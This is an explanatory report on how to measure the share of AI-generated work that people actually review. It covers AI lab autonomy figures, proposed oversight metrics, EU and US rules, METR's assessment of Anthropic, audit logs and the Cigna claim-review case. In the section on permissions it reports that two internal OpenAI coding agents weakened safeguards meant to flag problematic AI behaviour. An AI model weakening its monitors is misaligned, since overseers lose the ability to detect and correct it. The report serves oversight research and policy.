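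Using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its AI system Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, and that AI at least collaborates in more than 90% of it. *Comprehension Audits* quotes the definition of "leads" as AI "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. Taken literally, this means that a person approves everything in the 26%, so review coverage there would be 100%. But *Comprehension Audits* objects that the definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve. It also cites a post by Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool, that places Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption where people manage development by exception. If people look only at work an automatic check has flagged, their approval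 of the rest is nominal.

OpenAI reports how often its agents finish research tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increases may not be due only to better agents.

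An intervention is weak evidence that someone checked the work. A researcher might step in after reading the code and finding a mistake, or might only tell the agent to try again after the program crashed. *Comprehension Audits* makes this point about intervention rates, which it considers the closest thing the companies publish to a measure of understanding. A lack of intervention is even less informative. Agents now complete 46 of every 100 two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, and the researchers may have read all 46 results closely or none of them. The doubling since March could therefore have come with more checking, less checking or no change.

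The method for judging success matters too. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its September report on the same subject, an AI classifier decided whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 tasks are uncertain and agents succeed at 300 of the other 600. The published success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The uncertain tasks probably include many that are hard for people to check, which are the ones that matter most here. (The November report used an updated method.)

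The September report also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. If researchers had spent all their time watching agents in real time, they would have seen only about a third of what the agents did. They could have checked more than a third of the results, because reading a result usually takes less time than producing it.

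Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure measures how much the company still depends on people to get work done, so it would fall as agents improved even if reviewers read every line. It doesn't show how many changes people checked. A person can steer a change by typing one sentence and never open the code, while an engineer might carefully review a change from the other 12% after an agent finished it alone.

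These figures measure different things, so ranking the companies by them would be a mistake. OpenAI's 46% is a share of tasks of a certain length, Google DeepMind's 88% is a share of code changes, and Anthropic's 26% is a share of research work. None of them measures the share of output that a person examined or includes a detection rate, so they can't be converted into a verified share.

### Fourteen measures of automated research

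Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that would give more complete information. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Oversight capacity includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. A company can have this capacity but not use it, because of cost or negligence.

The oversight gap can therefore change for several reasons at once. Suppose a laboratory's AI-generated work needs 500 hours of expert review a week and gets 300, leaving a gap of 200 hours. Agents then double the work, but new tools halve the time each review takes, so the need is still 500 hours. If the agents also free researchers to spend another 100 hours reviewing, the gap falls to 100 hours. If the laboratory uses that time to start new projects instead, the gap stays at 200 hours or grows. This example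 uses hours for simplicity, but Chan and colleagues don't give the gap a unit. They track changes in how much oversight the work needs and avoid setting an absolute level, because people disagree about how much oversight is worthwhile.

The table lists the measures with the authors' ratings of how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
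|---|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on research tasks | High | Low |
| 2. The same, compared with people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches planted sabotage | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| 5. Improvements in computing efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
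| 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9. Defects by level of oversight | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10. Incidents of AI subverting research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| 12. How computing power is used | Moderate to high | High |
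| 13. Computing as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| 14. Lists of what AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Test results and staff opinions, the two measures with low sensitivity, reveal little about human review. Most of the more informative measures are harder to collect or more awkward to publish.

Measure 7 is a survey of the people responsible for major decisions, such as launching a training run or releasing a model, about what part AI played and what oversight anyone exercised over it. The AI might have drafted the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. A company could add these questions to the form managers already use to approve such decisions. Chan and colleagues list this measure among the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight, but in their detailed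 assessment they rate its feasibility as only low to moderate, because someone must first define which decisions count. They also warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Measure 7 would show how often those people accept an AI system's advice.

For measure 8, software would record how researchers divide their time, possibly using AI to classify what is on their screens. One category would be reviewing AI-generated work, and a statistician needs the hours spent on it to calculate an upper limit on review coverage. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting each activity as a percentage of working time. A percentage can mislead unless the company also publishes its headcount, which is part of measure 11. If the share of time spent on review rises from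 10% to 20% while the laboratory halves its research staff, the total hours of review stay the same. The software also can't record how hard someone is thinking, and employees may object to being watched.

OpenAI has started to publish figures of this kind. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), includes a section on how researchers spend their time. EconoTimes describes a tally of contributions by research area, in which safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September. The tally shows which subjects researchers worked on, but to measure oversight, OpenAI would have to separate the time they spent producing work from the time spent checking it.

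### Defects and permissions

Measure 9 comes closest to measuring the verified share. For a random selection of AI-generated outputs, the company would record whether a person reviewed each one, what kind of review it was, and how much AI helped. It would also record any defects, their severity, and whether somebody found them during review, before release or afterwards. These records could be used to calculate review coverage and roughly estimate the detection rate.

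The measured detection rate would probably be too high. Suppose reviewers find 30 defects and another 10 turn up after release. The reviewers seem to have caught 30 out of 40, or 75%, but if 20 more defects are still hidden in the code, they caught only half. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests and monitoring may miss some errors, and may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones.

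Comparing defect rates across levels of review can also mislead, because engineers may save full review for the riskiest changes. Suppose 6% of fully reviewed changes later turn out to be defective, against 4% of skimmed ones. Full review may still have helped, since many more of the risky changes might have been defective without it. A company could measure the effect of full review by choosing at random which changes get it, at least among those where a mistake would do little harm.

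Measure 14, a list of what AI systems may do and what approval each action needs, is easier to compile because a company that uses agents has to set their permissions anyway. It might show that agents may edit code freely but need a person's approval to start a training run. The list doesn't show how often agents take each type of action. If nine of ten types need approval but 99% of agents' actions are of the tenth type, people approve at most 1% of actions. Chan and colleagues add that companies may grant exceptions easily and that approval may be perfunctory. Agents can also depart from what a company intended. EconoTimes reports that in October OpenAI described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

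### Europe's database of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or otherwise restrict content. All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each entry records whether the platform used automated means to find the content and whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

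*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. No survey could ask about that many decisions one at a time, but a platform's software can fill in the field for each one automatically.

The field still doesn't measure meaningful verification. "Partially automated" could mean that a moderator read a post and its context before confirming the system's suggestion, or that they spent two seconds on each post in a queue. Suppose a platform reports a million restrictions: 700,000 fully automated, 250,000 partially automated and 50,000 not automated. If the first two groups count as AI-driven output, review coverage is at most 250,000 out of 950,000, or 26%. It could be much lower, depending on what people did in the partially automated cases.

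The database also covers only restrictions. If the same platform's system examined 100 million posts and left 99 million up, those 99 million decisions wouldn't appear. If nobody reviewed them, people would have reviewed at most about 0.25% of the system's decisions. Unlike a wrongly removed post, a threat that the system wrongly leaves up produces neither a record nor a user who may complain.

Researchers have found that platforms fill in the database inconsistently. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) examined 156 million statements from two months. Most of the decisions were automated, but X, formerly Twitter, reported using only non-automated methods. TikTok made over 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X. Differences in content and rules might explain some of that gap, but its size suggests that the companies also counted differently.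 Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them involving X. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the problem to the database's structure, which leaves platforms a lot of discretion.

These studies cover the first months of a new system, and reporting may have improved since. The Commission has introduced standard templates for platforms' transparency reports, which should make them easier to compare. The reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of a platform's automated moderation. But calculating a verified share requires a different figure, the rate at which human reviewers detect automated moderation errors.

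The Act does require human involvement at one point, when a user complains about a decision. The platform may not settle the complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the process. This protects people who complain, but it doesn't help to estimate the quality of uncontested decisions, because contested decisions aren't a random sample of all decisions.

### Legal duties of human oversight

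European data protection law instead gives people rights over decisions about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

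The word "solely" makes this rule less useful for statistics. A company may escape the restriction by putting a person into the process, so it has a reason to describe even a brief look as a human decision. Courts and regulators have tried to prevent this. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to lend. Under that ruling, a bank employee's signature doesn't necessarily make the process a human one.

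Full compliance with the GDPR wouldn't produce a national figure for how often people review automated decisions. A company must tell the person concerned that it is making an automated decision and give meaningful information about the logic, but it doesn't have to publish how many such decisions it makes or how many people ask for a review. If 200 of 100,000 rejected applicants ask for a review, the company may know that people re-examined 0.2% of its rejections, but each applicant knows only about their own case. The rule also covers only decisions about people, so it doesn't apply to an AI-written market report or a change to a bridge design.

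Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Comprehension Audits* notes that the overseers must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limitations, although the Act doesn't specify how well. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover much of what meaningful human verification needs, but they don't mention time to do the checking.

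Article 14 is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. AI law rarely requires people to check each item in this way.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then there will be little compliance to measure. Afterwards, regulators will be able to ask whether a company appointed overseers and gave them a working control, but Article 14 doesn't require the company to report how often the overseers used it. The Act's logging rules may preserve some of that information.

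In a provision quoted by Chan and colleagues, California law requires the largest AI developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. A developer can meet these requirements with written descriptions, without counting how much of its agents' work anyone reviewed.

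### What investors learn

US securities rules don't specifically require companies to report how much of their AI work people check. Public companies must describe their business, their material risks, and known trends likely to affect their results. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If a bank found that its AI lending system had approved thousands of bad loans without human review, it might have to disclose the problem. A bank that used the same system but knew of no losses might give only a general warning that AI can make errors.

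A company that publishes a figure for how much of its AI's work people review takes on a legal risk that it would avoid by publishing nothing. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for misleading claims about their use of AI. A company would take a similar risk if it falsely told investors that people review every AI decision. The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), however, that a pure omission doesn't breach the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can.

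The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report. But if AI agents posted ten million entries to the company's ledger, the officers would be certifying a report built on entries they hadn't examined. Management must also assess the company's controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives an opinion on those controls. These checks cover the process and don't show how many entries a person examined.

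### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside inspection should be able to overcome some of these weaknesses. In a detailed example from AI research, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent more than eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time and included about 15 interviews and a review of internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

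METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores that has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

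According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't fully examine the reasoning. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also lists the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know more about what is missing than they would from most company reports.

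METR measured speed, so its estimate doesn't show how much of Claude's work anyone checked. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data it received, which included training metrics, computing use, benchmark scores, forecasts and staff interviews. The description doesn't mention review rates or defects.

A dispute over an earlier Anthropic report shows how much wording can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the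 private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Both phrases accurately describe 1.97, but readers of the public version couldn't have known whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But it disputed how Anthropic read its own early-warning measure, calling it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

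Access also lets an evaluator judge how good the underlying data are. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that an internal survey on the use of a model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the number of respondents and the detail and framing of the questions, and noted that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A survey of how carefully Anthropic's staff review Claude's work could have the same faults, and an outsider who saw only the headline percentage couldn't detect them.

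### What happens when a figure becomes a target

Suppose a regulator or a large investor began to compare companies by review coverage, and one company's AI systems made a million code changes a year. If people properly reviewed 400,000 of them, spending ten minutes on each and catching half of the serious errors in them, the company's coverage would be 40% and its verified share would be 20%.

To report 90% coverage, the company has to cover another 500,000 changes. Reviewing them properly would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for 55 full-time reviewers at 1,500 hours each. Clicking "approve" after five seconds would take about 700 hours, less than half a year's work for one person. Both raise coverage to 90%, but proper review raises the verified share to 45%, while clicking leaves it at about 20%.

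Publication could even make checking worse. The company might spread its existing reviewers over all 900,000 changes, leaving about four and a half minutes for each. If they then caught only 20% of serious errors, the verified share would fall from 20% to 18% while published coverage more than doubled. The published figure would still be accurate, because a person would have looked at each of those changes.

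Companies can also lower the denominator by not counting agents' intermediate steps as output, or by describing heavily automated work as human work with AI assistance. Chan and colleagues worry that developers could understate automation for fear of government intervention. They also point out that companies may define human review differently, with one counting a quick glance and another a detailed audit. Their measure of defects by level of oversight would be harder to inflate by clicking through reviews, because errors discovered later would be reported alongside those reviews.

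### The case for confidential reporting

Chan and colleagues want governments to develop confidential reporting systems, which might publish only industry-wide totals. A regulator could set the definitions, inspect samples of the records and ask why coverage had jumped while the number of reviewers stayed the same. Companies would have less reason to make their figures look good to customers, although they would still want to impress the regulator.

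The paper's list of promising candidates for this system includes AI use in high-stakes decisions, incidents of subversion, and two measures of computing. It omits defects by level of oversight, which would be the most useful measure for estimating a verified share. According to the paper, this measure takes the most effort to collect, so it may have seemed too early to ask for. A government could begin with a small random sample of code changes from each developer.

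Industry-wide figures protect company secrets poorly when there are few companies. If three developers of equal size have coverage of 60%, 50% and 40%, the published average is 50%. The developer with 60% can work out that the other two average 45%. With only two developers, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. A statistical office could publish a range instead, or combine several years, but readers would lose detail they need.

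The argument over METR's report has tested confidential disclosure in practice. The chair of the British House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted text. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December 2026 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declining to provide the text or the omitted information and citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. White accepted that withholding this material makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

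The chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He recognised the case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still give it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy on that basis by 11 December. His distinction is sound, since a competitor learns nothing from a document that only the committee reads. Anthropic could reasonably ask how the committee would prevent leaks, but it didn't discuss confidential access in its letter.

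Secrecy is easier to defend for some of this information than for the rest. Details of how a company trains its models could help a rival build a better one, but the percentage of code changes that a person read would help a rival very little. Chan and colleagues rate data on defects by level of oversight as moderately to highly sensitive because it could reveal problems with oversight and raise safety concerns. The public would want this data for the same reasons that a company would prefer to withhold it.

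In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, makes a more general argument for publication. Auditors can verify compliance when a field has agreed standards, but research on losing control of AI has no settled methods, and companies don't make structured safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. In her view, we can't develop agreed standards if we have to rely on judgements whose basis we can't see. OpenAI likewise says that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

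This is a strong objection to keeping everything confidential. If a regulator and five companies agreed privately that a five-second look counts as a review, nobody outside could object. But much of what researchers need to argue about the measure contains no trade secrets. A government could publish the definition of a review, the sampling method, the range of results and a description of what it withheld, while keeping the code and each company's training data private.

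## Logs and audit trails of human review

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who or what produced, reviewed, changed and approved a piece of work. Software can write one automatically, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. An inspector can use it to trace a published percentage of human-reviewed work back to individual reviews. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an AI safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists traceable identity, auditability and human oversight among ten principles for managing AI agents. It says practice is much more mature for some of the ten than for others.

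### What a record has to hold

Suppose a lender's AI system drafts letters refusing loans, and an employee is supposed to check each letter before it goes out. The table shows the record for one letter.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Letter 48213 | Counting the letter once, however many people or agents handled it |
| System that made it | Model and version, 3 March, 10:02 | Including the letter in the total of AI-driven output |
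| Reviewer | Employee R17 | Showing that a person was involved, and whether they were qualified |
| What the reviewer saw | Letter and credit score, but no bank statements | Showing which errors they could have found |
| Time open | 14 seconds | Comparing with the time a competent reading takes |
| Decision | Approved | Calculating how often reviewers reject work |
| Edits | None | Showing which parts the reviewer must have read |
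| Later defects | 9 June: system misread the applicant's income | Estimating the detection rate |

The software has to create the record when the AI system hands over the letter. If it created the record only after a review, the log would contain only reviewed letters and coverage would always appear to be 100%. The record must also identify the exact version the reviewer saw, because an approval doesn't cover changes an agent makes afterwards. And whoever handles complaints needs the letter's identifier, or the lender can't connect an error discovered in June with a review in March.

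With these fields, the lender can work out how many of its approvals could have been real checks. Suppose its system drafts 10,000 letters and employees approve 9,000, for a coverage of 90%. A competent reading takes at least a minute, but 5,000 of the approvals took less than ten seconds, so at most 4,000 letters were read properly. For 1,500 of those, the reviewer never opened the bank statements. That leaves at most 2,500 letters that could have been checked for errors about income. The verified share for those errors is therefore at most 25%, and it is lower if the reviewers missed any.

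The calculation is reliable only if people do all their reading inside the system. An employee who printed 50 letters, read them on the train and approved them all the next morning would appear to have spent a few seconds on each. The lender should also keep the time spent on each letter, not just the average. If reviewers spend two seconds on each of 90 letters and ten minutes on each of ten others, the average is 62 seconds, which looks acceptable even though 90 of the 100 letters went unread.

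*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, suggests that AI companies also use transcripts of their researchers' exchanges with agents. The transcripts could show how precisely people specify the work, how often they ask an agent to explain itself, and how often and how long they inspect its output. Most of these measures are untested, and the paper warns that steady figures wouldn't prove that anyone understood the work.

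### An insurer's 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used a system called PXDX to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment. According to the records, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's PXDX ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compares each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which the company accepts it. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors signed the resulting refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that 50 took about ten seconds. A log that recorded only signatures would have shown review coverage of 100% for these refusals. PXDX applies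 a fixed list, so it is ordinary automation and not an AI system, but people can review AI-driven output in the same way.

Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. But one of the monthly scorecards Cigna sent its doctors showed that a single doctor had refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim would have got less than ten seconds on average.

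Cigna also says that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. That would take less time than reading a medical file and might be enough to confirm that two codes don't match, but it wouldn't reveal that a patient needed the procedure anyway. ProPublica describes a man whose $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

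Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal, so few such errors would reach the "later defects" field. If 10% of the 300,000 refusals were wrong and 5% of the affected patients appealed, the log would show 1,500 of the 30,000 errors.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PXDX is an "algorithm". On 31 March 2025, the judge dismissed the patients' claims for benefits but let some patients continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests and had competed unfairly. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he relied on Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

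By August 2026, the case had two remaining named plaintiffs and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed to keep filing arguments until March 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the court's schedule at the time set the trial for November 2027. Within about a year, internal records had showed how fast the reviews were, but a ruling on whether they were adequate will take much longer.

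### Making changes to a log visible

A company that expects an inspection or a lawsuit has a reason to falsify its log, for example by changing the recorded length of a review from 14 seconds to 14 minutes. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. The software calculates a cryptographic hash of each entry it writes. The hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the entry, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different entry with the same hash. The software copies each hash into the next entry before calculating that entry's hash, which links the entries in a chain.

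If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 501. Correcting the copy changes the fingerprint of entry 501, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 502, and so on to the end of the log. A company that controls the whole log could still recalculate every later entry, possibly within seconds. To prevent this, it can send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every evening. To alter Tuesday's entries on Friday without being detected, a manager would then have to make the altered log produce the same fingerprint the auditor received on Tuesday. The auditor learns nothing about customers from the fingerprints and needs to see the log only during an inspection.

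A chain of cryptographic fingerprints protects log entries only after the software has written the fingerprint that covers them. If it does so at the end of each day, a manager can still alter Tuesday's entries on Tuesday afternoon. The chain also can't reveal that a logged review time is misleading because the reviewer left a letter open while making coffee. Nor does it reveal outputs that were never logged, but an auditor can look for those by comparing the log with an independent count. If a lender's postal records show 10,400 refusal letters and its log contains 10,000, then 400 are missing from the log.

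### The logging rule in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act makes logging compulsory for high-risk AI systems but requires few of the fields in the lender's record. Under *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The appliedAI Institute, which publishes engineering guidance on the Act, notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record, because that depends on the system's purpose and risks. A log of inputs, outputs and faults might therefore comply without showing whether a person read anything.

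The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For these systems, the log must record at least the start and end of each use, the database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. These requirements cover the "reviewer" field but not how long each person looked or what they saw.

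The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Another article sets the same minimum for providers of these systems. Six months may be too short to estimate what share of errors human reviewers catch. Suppose an employer's AI system wrongly rejects job applicants with foreign degrees, and a researcher shows this nine months later. If the employer deleted its logs after six months, nobody can find out which rejections a person reviewed or what the reviewers saw.

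The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often point to an organisation chart as evidence that they have assigned the competent overseers the Act requires. It says they should instead be able to show a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging rule has the same postponed start dates as the Act's rules on human oversight. The National Law Review reports that the amendment setting those dates came into force on 27 July 2026. Companies that design their logs before the rule applies could add the missing fields voluntarily.

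### How trading firms mark decisions by algorithms

Financial regulators require firms to record whether a person or an algorithm made a decision. The EU's MiFID II rules, which took effect in January 2018, define algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price and in what quantity (quoted in *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading*, published in 2022 by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator).

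Firms mark their orders with two codes. *MiFID II / MiFIR Flagging Requirements*, a page of documentation for trading software, explains that one code identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and the other identifies the person or algorithm that decided how to execute it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) similarly distinguishes algorithms that decide what to buy or sell from algorithms that carry out orders. An annex to the regulation prescribes the content and format of firms' order records.

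Suppose a firm places 1,000 orders. Algorithms choose the investment and execute the order in 600 cases, and people do both in 100. In another 250, a person chooses the investment and an algorithm executes the order. In the last 50, an algorithm chooses the investment and a person executes the order. The codes would show that algorithms chose the investment in 650 cases and had some part in 900. A statistician could weight these figures by value, because every order also has a price and a quantity. Similar codes on loan decisions, letters and software changes would provide the denominator that surveys of AI use lack.

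The codes don't provide the numerator, because they identify who made a decision but not who checked it. A person may have examined all 600 fully automated orders before the firm placed them, or none. The codes also don't distinguish a simple rule from the 1990s from a modern AI system. A trader who buys whatever a chatbot recommends may appear in the records as the person who made the investment decision.

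### Human involvement in a million agent actions

AI companies can look for signs of human review in the records of their own services. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that the company's customers had built. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Claude read each call together with the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, and judged whether a person was involved.

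Claude judged that 73% of the calls had a person "in the loop in some way" and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It classed only 0.8% as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic describes its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. When its researchers checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found that no person was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. For example, a conversation may contain a user's message because the agent's job is to moderate it. If 10% of the calls that Claude attributed to human involvement were mistakes of this kind, the true figure would be 66%. The estimates could also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see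 it.

Anthropic's 73% and the 69% in Dynatrace's survey of business leaders are close but measure different things, so neither supports the other. Dynatrace asked about decisions that a person verifies, while Anthropic's figure includes any apparent human involvement, which is a much weaker standard than review.

Counting tool calls also gives long jobs more weight. If one agent makes 500 calls to rewrite a program with no human involvement, while 100 other agents make five calls each under close supervision, people are involved in 50% of the calls but 99% of the jobs. The rate also varied with the difficulty of the work in Anthropic's data. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

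The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample, and long jobs can contain several. If these actions were spread evenly, an agent that made 200 calls would have an 80% chance of taking at least one, but they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, such as customer service. The headline percentages don't show whether people approved these actions in particular, which would be more useful than the average for all actions. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some actions were real or part of a test.

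### Does oversight change form or fade?

The same study examined Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow whole sessions. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's researchers conclude that people oversee the agent differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and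 requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, quoted in *Comprehension Audits*, take nearly the opposite view, arguing that current ways of building and deploying agents "do not support effective human oversight – they contribute to its degradation". The interruption figures can't refute this because, like OpenAI's intervention rates, they don't measure whether anyone checked the work. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

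The study mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they dislike. The study also reports that Anthropic staff's average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It presents this fall as good news, since users gave Claude more autonomy and got better results. But if interruptions are a sign of active monitoring, the fall could also mean that staff were monitoring Claude less.

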